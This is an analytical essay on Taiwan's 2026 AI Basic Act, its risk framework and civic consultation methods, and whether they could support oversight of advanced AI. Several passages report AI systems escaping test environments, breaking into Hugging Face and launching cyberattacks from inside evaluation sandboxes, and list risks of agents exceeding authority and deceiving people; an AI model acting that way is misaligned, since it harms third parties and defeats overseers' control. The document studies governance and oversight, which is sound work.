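The Act contains no penalties. According to the lawyers Li and Hsiung, in *AI Watch*, it places no obligations on the private sector. One clause comes close by requiring a warning on products that officials have judged high-risk, but because there is no penalty for omitting the warning, companies can in practice wait until a ministry writes its own rule.

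Under Article 11, if the rules on AI clash with another law, officials should interpret them in the way that favours new technology and services. Mok and Chu (2026), in *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*, take this as a signal to developers that Taiwan puts innovation first. They leave out the condition, in the same sentence of the Act, that the interpretation must also respect the seven principles. So a company could not use Article 11 to defend a system that plainly discriminated. It would have a better chance where the principles are vague, for example on how much a bank must explain about a refused loan.

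Article 17 requires the government to settle who is liable for high-risk AI and to set up compensation or insurance for people it harms. These duties do not apply to research and development before a system is put into use, but they apply once developers test the system in a real environment or offer it as a product or service. Other laws, such as those on personal data, still cover the research.

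### Who wrote the Act, and whom they asked

Jason Hsu, the legislator who had helped create vTaiwan and later complained that politicians ignored it, introduced the first bill. He and his co-sponsors, 21 legislators in all, proposed it in May 2019, according to *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* (章忠信, 2026). The Taiwan People's Party introduced its own version in September 2022, and several other legislators later did the same.

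The NSTC published the government's draft on 15 July 2024 and took comments until 13 September (Digital Policy Alert, *National Science and Technology Council opened consultation on basic law on Artificial*), the standard 60-day notice period under Join's rules. The cabinet approved the bill on 28 August 2025, almost a year after comments closed. An official's report on a conference trip, *荷蘭 World Summit AI論壇參訪行程* (王, 2025), says only that many rounds of discussion took place in between.

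One dispute in that period was over which part of the government would be in charge. Chuang and Kuo report in *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations* that the cabinet had moved responsibility from the NSTC to moda, but parliament gave it back to the NSTC. They also question how the NSTC will cope with the work, much of which the Act still assigns to moda.

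vTaiwan's volunteers held their own consultation on regulating AI in December 2024, eight months before the cabinet approved the bill, so officials had time to use the results. But few people took part. There is a slight resemblance between the results and the law. People at the volunteers' workshop leaned a little against compulsory disclosure of algorithms, and the Act calls for disclosure about what AI systems produce, not publication of their code. Companies' interest in protecting trade secrets, which the Act also mentions, is a likelier reason for that choice.

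Taiwan therefore put its main AI law through its ordinary procedure. Anyone could comment on the draft, but each person responded separately to a text officials had already written. In the Uber consultation, by contrast, people gave their opinions before the government had decided on its rules. AI would have suited that method because it was the kind of new topic Tang thought vTaiwan handled best.

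Similarly, Mok and Chu's main criticism of the Act is that it does not make clear what part civil society can play in shaping policy or monitoring how officials carry it out. They urge the government to draw on Taiwan's strong tradition of civic activism.

### The human rights assessment

When parliament passed the Act, it added a resolution giving moda and other agencies three months to assess how AI could affect human rights, children and gender equality. moda's *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告* (2026) covers the human rights part. Officials held a launch meeting on 23 January, collected questionnaires until 13 February and wrote the first draft between 23 and 26 February. The cabinet sent the report to parliament on 20 March, three days before the deadline.

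The questionnaire described 18 situations, such as a government office using AI to decide welfare claims without a person checking the results. Respondents scored how likely each situation was and how much harm it would do, both from 1 to 5. moda multiplied the two scores to get a risk value between 1 and 25. It received 38 usable replies from experts and government agencies.

| Situation | Likelihood | Harm | Risk value | Rank of 18 |
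|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes cyberattacks easier | 4.67 | 4.10 | 19.11 | 1 |
| AI produces illegal or harmful content | 4.39 | 4.32 | 18.96 | 2 |
| A few companies control key AI capabilities | 4.05 | 3.95 | 16.00 | 8 |
| AI can manipulate or deceive people | 4.14 | 3.67 | 15.19 | 13 |
| AI raises intellectual property problems | 3.97 | 3.37 | 13.39 | 18 |

Multiplying the scores suits everyday problems better than rare disasters. A catastrophe that respondents think very unlikely gets 1 × 5 = 5, while a minor nuisance that happens all the time gets 5 × 2 = 10. The scale also stops at 5, so a respondent who gives that score to a ruined reputation cannot give a higher one to a disaster that kills thousands.

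The report contains an error about manipulation and deception, the situation most relevant to advanced AI. According to the text, this is one of the few cases in which experts rated the harm higher than the likelihood, a sign that they were very wary of it. But the table lists 4.14 for likelihood and 3.67 for harm. Either the analysis is wrong or somebody swapped two columns. Experts and ministries reviewed the draft before publication and evidently missed the mistake.

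People likely to be affected had little say. Civic and human rights groups attended one meeting, on 9 February, along with academics, lawyers and officials. moda acknowledges that the report largely lacks first-hand opinions from the groups AI directly affects because time was short. It also admits that its choice of experts left gaps in its coverage of some disadvantaged groups, which could have distorted the ranking. The ministry suggests consulting more widely if assessments become permanent.

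By 11 March, according to 邱, moda had held six consultation meetings on the assessments and its planned risk framework. 蔡壽洤, head of the ministry's digital strategy department, said the meetings were meant to build consensus among industry, officials and academics. Six meetings in about two months is a reasonable effort for a small team with a deadline. But the participants were invited specialists, and it is hard to see how an ordinary citizen with a complaint about an algorithm could have taken part.

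### How the risk framework works

moda published its framework on 7 July 2026, and it took effect that day, according to CNA's *數發部公告AI風險分類框架 助各部會識別評估與應對* (2026). moda's *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework* page calls it a "common language" for ministries. It sorts 20 types of risk into three classes.

| Class | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the technical design of AI systems | 8 | Security holes, discrimination, dangerous capabilities |
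| Problems in operation and in how people use AI | 6 | Over-reliance, fraud, agents that exceed their authority |
| Effects on society and the environment | 6 | Concentration of power, worse jobs, manipulation of public opinion |

The framework asks each ministry to list the uses of AI in its field, identify the risks of each use, judge how serious they are and decide what to do. Suppose, for example, that hospitals start using a chatbot, built on a foreign company's general-purpose model, to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. The health ministry would first record what the chatbot does and who uses it, then go through the 20 types and probably tick false information and over-reliance.

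Next, the ministry would ask whether the chatbot could cause serious harm without any safeguards. Even if a nurse now checks every decision, the ministry has to ignore that check at this stage. A wrong decision could delay urgent treatment and kill somebody, so this use is high-risk. Only then would the ministry consider whether the nurse and existing medical laws provide enough protection. If they don't, it could require an outside audit, detailed records or advance approval. In any case, it would have to require a warning and settle who is liable for mistakes.

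This is a better test than the one in the March questionnaire, because any possibility of serious harm is enough to meet it, however small. But almost any use of AI could do serious harm in some conceivable case, so much depends on what each ministry counts as serious. UDN's *政院將成立 AI 戰略委員會 強化風險分級與資料治理* reports that moda's deputy minister said moda would respect each ministry's judgment about what is high-risk and point them to European and other international standards.

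Ministries also have reasons to be lenient. Under the framework, they are to weigh the drawbacks of not adopting AI and avoid regulation that would hold back innovation. A ministry that promotes an industry may see those drawbacks more easily than the risks of AI.

The list changed between March and July. moda added AI agents that act beyond their authority and the use of AI to manipulate democratic debate. Agents are programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, and moda warns that several of them could trigger one another's actions before anyone can step in. It also cut a passage from the March questionnaire about highly autonomous systems that might improve themselves and escape human control. In the July version, moda says more mildly that AI may depart from what its developers intended in ways that are hard to correct. A neighbouring entry partly makes up for the cut. It covers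 systems that can deceive people, acquire resources by themselves or develop new abilities, which moda says could do large-scale damage if someone misused or lost control of them.

The framework offers the public very little. Its introduction refers citizens who want to raise a concern about AI to an explanation of how interested parties can take part. That explanation is one paragraph in favour of cooperation with industry, academics and other fields, and it gives no address, procedure or deadline for a reply. Someone with a concern would do better to start a petition on Join. Under the checklist, ministries "should preferably" discuss their assessments with the people affected, but they do not have to.

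### The committee and the 2028 deadline

On 21 May 2026, Premier Cho told the cabinet that he would chair the special committee (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee*, 2026). He also set out a timetable, which 鍾 (2026) lists in more detail in *政院成立AI戰略特別委員會 研擬國家發展綱領*. Government bodies had to assess the risks of their own AI use by July, the month moda's framework appeared, and write internal rules for that use within a year. Ministries have until January 2028 to write rules for their fields and bring existing laws into line with the Act.

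The Act requires ministries to write risk rules as the need arises, so a ministry could decide that its existing laws are enough and still meet the 2028 deadline. Taiwan holds its presidential election in January 2028, so the ministers who write the rules may not be the ones who enforce them.

At its first meeting, on 23 June, the committee discussed "sovereign AI", meaning AI that Taiwan controls itself, and Cho chose education, medicine, finance and the courts for demonstration projects, according to CNA's *卓榮泰定調主權AI 應用涵蓋教育醫療金融司法* (2026). 陳 (2026) reported in *卓榮泰主持國家AI戰略委員會首次會議 成員蔣萬安、盧秀燕都缺席* that members Chiang Wan-an and Lu Shiow-yen, the KMT mayors of Taipei and Taichung, did not attend. They may have been busy, but the committee is one of the few places where the two camps could work on AI together, and it will be of little use for that if only one camp attends.

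The Act requires the committee to include representatives of civil organisations concerned with AI, as well as scholars and industry. Press reports of the NSTC's plans, such as UDN's *因應AI基本法上路 數發部將發布風險分類框架、教育部公告學習指引*, mention ministers, local leaders, scholars and industry but not these organisations, though the journalists may have shortened the list. The term "civil organisations" is also broad enough to include a trade association, so the government could obey the law without appointing anyone from a group like g0v or the Taiwan Association for Human Rights. The committee has to meet only once a year, so such a member would have few chances to object.

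### Asking citizens about AI

Taiwan has used participatory methods on AI outside the lawmaking process. An alignment assembly is a public deliberation held to collect citizens' judgments on how AI should behave or how governments should control it. Konya, Turan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind such exercises in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023). They argue that the most powerful AI systems should serve the "will of humanity", meaning everyone's considered preferences about the future. They picture these preferences as a huge table with one row for each person. Deliberation would fill in part of the table, which developers or governments would use to guide what AI systems do.

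Konya and colleagues take no position on the best way to combine the rows into a decision. The organisers of an assembly have to choose a method, and their choice affects the result. The consensus score in Polis, for example, depends on how the software divides people into groups.

In 2023, while Tang was minister, moda worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, on alignment assemblies in Taiwan. The following year, moda held a larger one online about information integrity, which includes fraudulent advertisements that use faked images of celebrities. The usual figures are 200,000 text-message invitations and 447 participants.

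That is about one participant for every 450 invitations. Texting people at random is fairer than vTaiwan's approach of waiting for enthusiasts to find a website, because it reaches people who had never thought of taking part. But participants still select themselves, and those who accept are probably more interested in the subject than those who ignore the message. Organisers can balance the final group by age, sex and region, but not easily by interest.

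Admirers link this assembly to the anti-fraud law that parliament passed in July 2024, which places duties on platforms that carry advertisements. The assembly came before the law, but scams were already a political problem and no party wanted to be seen defending them, so a similar law might have passed anyway. The best evidence of the assembly's influence would be a clause that was missing from the government's draft before the assembly, that participants asked for and that then appeared in the bill. Even if the assembly did shape the law, developers of advanced AI are harder for Taiwan to regulate than advertising platforms, which it can fine for what they show to people in Taiwan.

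Recursive Public came closer to those developers. OpenAI funded the project, in which vTaiwan's volunteers worked with Chatham House, a British research institute, on ways to involve the public in decisions about AI. The volunteers gained money, foreign partners and the attention of a leading AI company. But OpenAI had no obligation to adopt their recommendations, or even to reply in public, so participants had less formal influence over it than a successful petitioner on Join has over a Taiwanese ministry. A group that depends on a company's grant may also be slower to criticise that company.

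### Testing and computing power

To check an AI company's claims, a government needs people who can test the company's systems, computers to run the tests on, and access to the systems. moda opened an AI evaluation centre in December 2023. The following March, its industry agency produced *人工智慧(AI)產品與系統評測參考指引(草案)* (2024), draft guidelines for testing AI products and systems, with the help of two public research institutes. The guidelines set out basic requirements, a test procedure and a list of what to test. The list is only about four pages long, so it can do no more than outline the tests.

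The Act has since given this work a legal basis. It requires moda and other agencies to provide or recommend tools for judging AI, and to consult civic groups, industry, scholars and lawyers when developing them. This is the Act's clearest opening for civic technical capacity, because volunteers who can write a good test could influence what every ministry checks. But g0v's work on AI has so far concentrated on language data and education, so it would need new skills to make much use of the opportunity.

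moda has very little computing power. In March 2026, according to UDN's *全球瘋AI 林宜敬：台灣會掌握自己的主權AI發展 「至少保持話語權」*, the digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, told legislators that it had 40 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. It had planned to buy 100 the year before, but the budget had not gone through. The article is confused about whether any of the 100 arrived. Lin called the government's supply pitiful next to the 10,000 GPUs that the electronics company Foxconn planned to install in Taiwan. He added that most of the state's computing power belongs to the NSTC, so moda's 40 understate what the government could use if the two bodies cooperated.

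Forty GPUs are too few to train a leading model but may be enough to examine one. If each has 80 gigabytes of memory, a common size, the total is 3,200 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns during training, takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. So moda could probably load a very large published model. Thorough testing would still be slow, because it requires running the model many thousands of times, and the GPUs may also be needed for other work.

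When a developer keeps its model private, moda's main problem would be getting access, and more GPUs would not help with that. Such models run on the company's own computers, and an outside tester sees only what the company allows.

### How far this reaches advanced AI

moda has clearly thought about the dangers of advanced AI. Among the examples of serious harm in its framework are a system that helps somebody obtain controlled dangerous materials, one that paralyses the country's financial settlement system, and an agent that breaks into critical infrastructure. The framework also warns that a few organisations could monopolise advanced AI because it needs so much money, expertise and computing power.

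However, the framework gives responsibility for these dangers to ministries that regulate particular industries. A model that can plan a cyberattack has that ability whatever people use it for. In the hospital example, the health ministry would have no reason to test whether the chatbot's underlying model could attack a bank, and the financial regulator would have no reason to look at a hospital chatbot. Each could fill in its form correctly without anyone examining the model itself. The framework also excludes military uses, which the government may be least willing to let outsiders examine.

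Most advanced AI is developed abroad, which is a harder problem for Taiwan. Lin told legislators that if all the models are overseas, Taiwanese law cannot reach them. He argues that the models the government uses should run inside Taiwan. That would protect official data and keep services going if a foreign company cut off access. But moving a model to a Taiwanese data centre would not make it safer, because a model behaves much the same wherever it runs. Officials would also still have to rely on its developer to tell them how it was trained.

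The Act requires the premier's committee to hold a special meeting if there is a sudden emergency or major event involving AI. The meeting could quickly bring together ministers, mayors, scientists and civic groups, as the government did less formally in 2020 over masks. But in 2020 the government already had the data that the programmers needed. If a foreign company's model caused an emergency, most of the important information would belong to the company, and the Act gives the committee no power to demand it.

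## Whether the model could be extended to oversight of advanced AI

Scaling up Taiwan's model could mean including more people, having other countries copy it, or applying it to a harder task. Success at one is little evidence of success at the others. For example, a city that gets ten times as many residents to vote on Polis learns more about what they want, but it gets no better at finding out what an unreleased AI model can do.

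### More people and other countries

In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to collect ideas for a 25-year plan. About a tenth of the city, 7,890 residents, took part and cast just over a million votes on 3,940 statements. The number of participants was several times the most reliable count for vTaiwan's Uber consultation.

The average participant voted about 130 times, or on only 3% of the statements, compared with up to 39% in the Uber consultation. Polis fills the gaps with averages, so a bigger conversation can rest on thinner evidence about each person. More than 2,300 of the statements had over 80% support among those who voted on them. This is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems, because most statements on Polis attract more agreement than disagreement. The city also still has to decide which of the popular suggestions to fund.

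In February 2025, California began Engaged California, a state programme modelled on Taiwan's. It first asked people affected by the Los Angeles wildfires about the recovery, and later asked state employees how to make the government more efficient. In both American cases, officials adopted the tools without a local equivalent of g0v embarrassing them first. The programmes resemble Join more than vTaiwan. They are evidence that governments elsewhere can adopt Taiwan's consultation methods, but not that a state and its critics can strengthen each other outside Taiwan.

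Japan has more of the model's civic side. According to Liu and Chiang, Code for Japan has a core team of 20 part-time members and works with 67 local communities. It promotes Decidim, an open-source participation platform, to local governments, schools and companies, and hopes its use will one day be normal. The methods have also entered Japanese party politics. In 2024 Takahiro Anno, an engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo and used AI to sort voters' comments on his manifesto. He came fifth with about 150,000 votes, and won a seat in the upper house the next year. A party with its own voters may protect a method for longer than a sympathetic minister can, but rival parties then have a reason to avoid it.

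Taiwan's size is probably the easiest of its advantages to do without, since a city or an American state can take the national government's role. Other places can't and shouldn't copy the threat from China, but a natural disaster may bring officials and volunteers together in a similar way, as it did in California, though perhaps only until the rebuilding ends. The volunteers are the hardest part to reproduce. A government can install Polis in a week, but g0v built its skills over years, mostly without official help.

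### Six premises about a harder task

Someone who thinks that Taiwan's arrangement could oversee advanced AI has to defend six premises:

1. Oversight needs the public's judgment about which risks are acceptable.
2. It needs technical measurement of what models can do.
3. The people doing it need access to the models and enough computing power.
4. Somebody must be able to halt a release.
5. All of this must keep pace with the technology.
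6. Taiwan's arrangement supplies these things, or people could adapt it so that it does.

The first five describe oversight anywhere. The sixth concerns Taiwan, and it may be true of some requirements and false of others.

### Whose judgment about risk

A laboratory can measure how often a model breaks into a test network. If the same model also finds security holes before criminals do, someone has to decide how much of that ability to break in people should accept in return. Measurement can't settle that question because it depends on values, and the people who would suffer the damage have a good claim to help decide it.

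Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites a poll in which 67% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. A regulator can learn from this which way the public leans, but not which model to hold back. Introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) similarly writes that polls give only broad indicators of how people would judge a particular proposal. In a deliberation, people can consider a trade-off and hear the arguments before they answer.

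Taiwan knows how to run such discussions, but asking the public whether AI should be safe would produce empty agreement, just as asking whether the rules for Uber should be fair would. A better question would be, for example, whether a company may release a model that lets an unskilled person break into a hospital's network, if hospitals have first had a month to find and fix their own weaknesses.

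It is also unclear which public to ask. Konya and colleagues distinguish systems that affect one community, which should follow that community's wishes, from those that affect everyone. Advanced AI affects everyone, and Taiwan has about 0.3% of the world's population. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Tang made a similar suggestion in a conversation published by the Ministry of Digital Affairs, when OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba asked her how far a broader group of people could settle questions of AI policy, and where such systems fail. She answered that global deliberation would have to work at several levels at once, and that one of its methods should be assemblies of randomly selected people.

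Critics can reply that most people cannot intuitively judge small chances of very large disasters. The public may agree. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026), which favours more public consultation, cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government and industry to set limits on AI. But a decision to hand the work to experts is itself a public judgment, and people can choose a limit without knowing how to test for it. The first premise therefore holds for general limits, but it is much less convincing as a claim that the public should vote on each model.

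### Measuring what models can do

Taiwan's AI evaluation centre tests models on school subjects and local values, not on how dangerous they are. 聯合新聞網's *台灣主權 AI 評測出爐 近40家業者參與、4家國產模型表現亮眼* reports its September 2026 results. The centre tested models on the Chinese and social studies papers from the last five years of a university entrance exam, then on questions about "Taiwan values" where Taiwanese society broadly agrees. Nearly 40 domestic companies took part, and the foreign participants included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

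These tests meet a need, because models trained mostly on text from elsewhere often misunderstand Taiwan's laws and politics. They do not show whether a model can attack a power station. The centre is also set up to help companies. It offers free tests and coaching, while a commercial test costs an estimated NT$1 million to NT$2 million. The ministry will publish a good result only if the company agrees. That is a sensible way to encourage small firms to come forward, but a safety inspector would have to publish bad results even if the company objected.

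The UK AI Security Institute is a closer example of the state capacity Taiwan would need. This government body employs specialists to test leading companies' models for dangerous abilities, often before release, but its access depends largely on agreements with the developers. To build a similar institute, Taiwan would have to hire people whom AI companies can pay far more and persuade those companies to provide access to their models.

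Civic groups can do this work too. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports that outside evaluators had to explain what had happened. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, produced a 91-page report that August. METR has full-time specialists and working relationships with the companies. g0v relies on volunteers who come and go, and it has not tried to build civic technical capacity at this level.

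The closest Taiwanese precedent is LASS, a volunteer network of air-pollution sensors. Volunteers could similarly record the failures of chatbots that are already on sale, especially in Taiwanese languages that foreign testers are likely to neglect. However, anyone can sample the air with a sensor on a balcony, while volunteers would need a company's permission to test a model before its release, and some of the worst risks may appear on the day it is released.

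### Getting access to closed models

An AI model can be forked only if its developer publishes it. Taiwan's government science council built its language model, TAIDE, on Gemma and other openly available models, adding local material such as official documents and texts in indigenous languages. An official told Nikkei Asia, as UDN reports, that the strategy was to stand on the shoulders of giants. But developers decide what to publish, and they usually keep their most capable models to themselves.

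In an August 2026 talk, recorded in the public speech archive SayIt as *2026-08-29 Platform Originals* (2026), Tang said that people who used to depend on whatever engineers gave them can now ask an AI agent to build a better version overnight. This makes it much easier for volunteers to fork ordinary software, but it does not help anyone fork the model that the agent runs on.

Events that spring showed how little access Taiwan had to advanced AI. In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations early use of Claude Mythos, a model that had found thousands of serious security flaws, so that they could repair their systems before others had similar tools. *趨勢科技納入Anthropic計畫 林宜敬：台灣資安防線不容有失* (邱) reports that the first group was American except for one British institution, and included no Taiwanese company. Lin Yi-jing, the digital minister, said his ministry had been quite nervous. Trend Micro,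 a security company with Taiwanese founders and a Japanese stock market listing, joined in June.

By the end of September, the ministry was working with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to obtain advanced models and scan government systems with them, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI Agent 攻防加劇 林宜敬：以AI對抗AI、先掃政府系統找漏洞*. This access would be useful, but Taiwan would have it as a customer. A company that provides a model for checking Taiwan's defences has not thereby agreed to let Taiwan judge whether the model is safe to release.

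Computing power is a smaller problem. moda had only 40 GPUs in March 2026, but Lin told UDN that Taiwan should have more than 10,000 within a year, many of them in data centres that the government is encouraging private companies to build. *Wistron backs Taiwan's sovereign AI effort with 2.4 million computing hours* (Lee, 2026) reports a gift from an electronics manufacturer, equal to about 274 GPUs running all year if those are hours on a single GPU. But Lin has described official help with computing as support for training models, and testers mostly need to run models that others have trained. Unless the government reserves some capacity for independent tests, volunteers and academics may get none. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Tang for Lawfare, warns of a "tokenocracy", in which only people who can afford to run AI at scale can do the research that holds its developers to account.

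Companies have begun to offer some access voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A bipartisan American bill, the FRONTIER Act, would embed evaluators in the leading companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). OpenAI supports the bill.

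Embedded evaluators would see far more than a volunteer with a public chatbot, but they would run the same risk of co-optation as a civic hacker who joins the cabinet. They would depend on their host company for information, and perhaps for pay or their next job. In a paper that month, the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, warned about capture. In Taiwan, most of the groups that took the government to court had not helped it build things. By analogy, embedded evaluators would need critics outside the company who do not depend on its goodwill and can ask why a report is late or thin.

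### Stopping a release

Somebody has to be able to act on what outside testers find. In the same Broadband Breakfast article, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology says that such testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

Uber was also a foreign company, but Taiwan could put pressure on it because it needed drivers, cars and paying passengers there. The government could fine Uber, refuse it a licence or ask for the removal of its app. An AI developer can release a model in California without doing anything in Taiwan. Taiwan's courts and protesters have stopped their own government from using technology, but neither has comparable power over a foreign laboratory.

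The American government has more power, though the legal basis for it is shaky. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order directing a group led by the National Security Agency to draft a framework for reviewing models. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before release. While officials were writing the framework, an export control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to limited groups for two weeks. So a state can interrupt the use of an advanced model, at least when the developer is within its territory.

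The United States may change these rules, but nobody in Taiwan would have a vote on the changes. In December 2026, Wiblin thought the new Congress might have large bipartisan majorities for protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report incidents and perhaps requiring "kill switches". An ordinary bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House of Representatives.

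The same power can be used against Taiwan's interests. *G7 AI fight moves to who controls frontier model access* (Li, 2026) describes a dispute among rich democracies over who may use the most powerful AI systems and whether governments can cut off access. If Taiwan comes to rely on American models to defend its networks, an American order meant to make AI safer could weaken those defenses.

### Keeping pace

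Attackers are exploiting software flaws much sooner, according to a tracker cited by Taiwan's cybersecurity agency and reported by UDN. The median time between the publication of a flaw and the first attack that uses it fell from 771 days in 2018 to four hours in 2024, and in 2026 attacks typically began before publication.

Taiwan's consultations take much longer. The Polis vote on Uber ran for four weeks before the public meeting, and a participation officer needs one to three months to prepare a one-day workshop. Lin says laws are too slow as well, because the technology may have changed by the time parliament passes a bill. He noted that AI agents had only taken off in the previous six months. The mask map went online in three days, but the volunteers who built it already had the data and did not need to settle a disagreement about values.

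The best answer is to hold the slow discussions before anyone needs the result, because people's views about acceptable risk change more slowly than AI models do. An assembly could decide in January which abilities should trigger a delay, and experts could apply its decision to a model that appears in June. But limits set in advance may miss whatever is new. moda's list of risks gained two entries between March and July 2026, so an assembly would probably have to meet at least twice a year.

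### Tang's proposals

In a September 2026 interview with a Japanese broadcaster, published as SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang, too, said that AI tools improve month by month and society's capacity to check them cannot keep up. She compared the tools to means of transport, which range from bicycles to rockets. She said that translation is known to be safe and should speed up, but that computing power for systems we understand even less than rockets should go into safe areas instead. That amounts to stopping some of the work at the leading companies, although she presents it as a change of direction, not a general slowdown.

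In her August talk, she recommends experimenting freely where mistakes are reversible, and adding testing, accountability and institutional constraints where they are not. She also argues that a system built for one purpose, such as working out the shapes of proteins, is much easier to check than one that can do anything. She is surely right, but the leading companies are building systems that can do almost anything, and her advice to choose a purpose first does not cover how a government should examine them.

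The "6-Pack of Care", which Tang developed with Caroline Green, an AI ethics researcher at Oxford, has the same strength and weakness. It applies the ethics of care, which starts from people's dependence on one another, to the design of AI. Its six parts are attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis. Under symbiosis, each AI system serves a particular community and does not expand beyond it. A town could hold its own chatbot to that standard. It is harder to see how the standard would apply to a single model with hundreds of millions of users, unless its developer or a government broke it up into smaller ones.

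Tang's most practical proposal concerns closed models. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026), she points out that a company may publish safety tests of a model, but outsiders cannot confirm that the company is selling the model it tested or that the test records are complete. She suggests three steps.

- The developer publishes a hash of each version it releases. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one number in the model would produce a different code. The developer also runs the model in a way that always gives the same output for the same input, so that others can repeat a test.
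- The developer runs its published safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that certifies what ran there. The environment keeps full transcripts that nobody can alter later.
- The developer deposits an exact copy of the model, to be opened on a schedule fixed in advance. One possible date is when openly available models have overtaken it on every risk that people are tracking. Outsiders can then repeat the tests and compare the results with the transcripts.

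Before the copy is opened, the developer could prove that a particular answer came from the deposited model, without revealing the model itself, by using a mathematical technique called a zero-knowledge proof.

This is the most promising adaptation of g0v's methods to advanced AI, because it lets people check later instead of requiring immediate openness. Volunteers would be good at much of the work, such as writing the software that repeats the tests, dividing thousands of transcripts among many readers, as they did with the Control Yuan's paper records, and publishing any mismatch.

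But the proposal can't show whether a developer ran the right tests, only that the tests it reported were genuine. A developer could provide an accurate record without ever having tested for some dangerous ability. The most thorough check also comes late, since the copy stays closed until its abilities have become common. Customers usually use a model with added instructions, filters and tools. A company could change any of these without changing the model's hash, so the published version would have to cover them as well. Finally, Tang's plan needs the developers' consent or a law in the countries where they work.

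### The case for closed, expert control

Many people who worry about catastrophic risks would reject Taiwan's habit of publishing everything. They would see overseeing advanced AI as more like guarding dangerous germs than regulating taxis. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network may help somebody else do the same. Each extra group with access is another place from which a spy could steal the model. In an emergency, one official with clear authority can act while a committee is still collecting opinions.

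In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take this path whatever anyone recommends. He argues that states have always absorbed technologies that threatened their monopoly on force, and will do the same with AI that can attack infrastructure. He also writes that Anthropic's systems have launched cyberattacks from inside the UK AI Security Institute's testing environments. If that can happen at a well-funded government institute, it is a good reason not to give the same models to participants in a hackathon. But Leicht fears that control will end up with intelligence agencies or political appointees, and he looks for security measures that distribute some of the power.

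Closed institutions also fail. In June 2026, moda admitted poor management after reports that staff at Taiwan's national cybersecurity institute had used an internal flaw to access sensitive data, according to CNA's *資安院內部駭侵案 數發部承認管理疏失6月底檢討* (2026). A legislator proposed cutting the institute's grant by NT$10 million. Parliament could respond only because the affair had become public. An institute like this might well hold a dangerous AI model or the results of testing one.

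The two sides disagree less once they separate the test methods from the threshold for review. De Mooy accepts that the government may keep its test methods classified, but wants it to publish the level of ability that triggers a review. American export rules have worked this way for decades. They published the key length above which an encryption product needed approval, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. The White House has chosen to keep its whole AI framework secret, not just the tests.

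| Information | Who could safely have it |
|---|---|
| The limits on acceptable ability | Everyone |
| Whether a model exceeded them | Everyone, perhaps after a delay for repairs |
| Test questions and successful attacks | Vetted experts, some of them outside government |
| The model itself | The developer, and evaluators under tight security |

Under this division, citizens would help set the limits and could see whether anyone enforced them. They would have to take the experts' measurements partly on trust, which Taiwan's civic hackers have seldom agreed to do. Tang's sealed records would reduce the trust needed, because someone could eventually check the measurements.

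### Chips and diplomatic exclusion

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the chips that AI developers need to run the leading models. In principle, Taiwan's government could block chip shipments to developers that refuse access to outside testers.

Cutting off chip supplies would be a poor threat for Taiwan to make. The United States is Taiwan's main arms supplier and already wants more chips made on American soil. The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026) puts TSMC's investment in Arizona at US$265 billion. An executive at another large Taiwanese chip company said that, politically, "I don't think we have a choice" about manufacturing abroad. A cutoff would speed up the move abroad and use up Taiwan's leverage. Developers could also keep using the chips they already own.

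Taiwan's export rules are also becoming less independent, even as they give it more legal control over chips. The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* reports that the economy minister plans to make it a crime to send restricted AI hardware to China. He said some of the new controls would correspond to American ones because of promises in a trade agreement.

Taiwanese ministers instead use the country's role in chipmaking to ask for inclusion. When no Taiwanese company was in the first group to use Claude Mythos, Lin kept telling American officials that a successful attack on Taiwan would damage the AI industry everywhere. Trend Micro was later admitted, which is consistent with Lin having had some effect, but as a large security company it had a strong case of its own. The foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, argued similarly in *Foreign Affairs* that November. China Money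 Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026) reports his argument that Taiwan is an indispensable partner and not a competitor. A government that presents itself this way could plausibly ask for a place among the testers, but could not easily tell American companies to stop.

Even friendly organisations stop short of treating Taiwan as a full member. Pax Silica, an American initiative on chip and AI supply chains, had 25 signatories by November 2026, and the State Department listed Taiwan separately as a "Non-Signatory Participant". Taiwan had attended the group's June summit in Washington on the same terms, according to CNA. Taiwan's large chip industry did not make it a signatory even there, so it can expect worse treatment from bodies in which China has a say. An AI treaty run through the United Nations, which does not admit Taiwan, would probably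 bind it in practice to rules it had not helped write.

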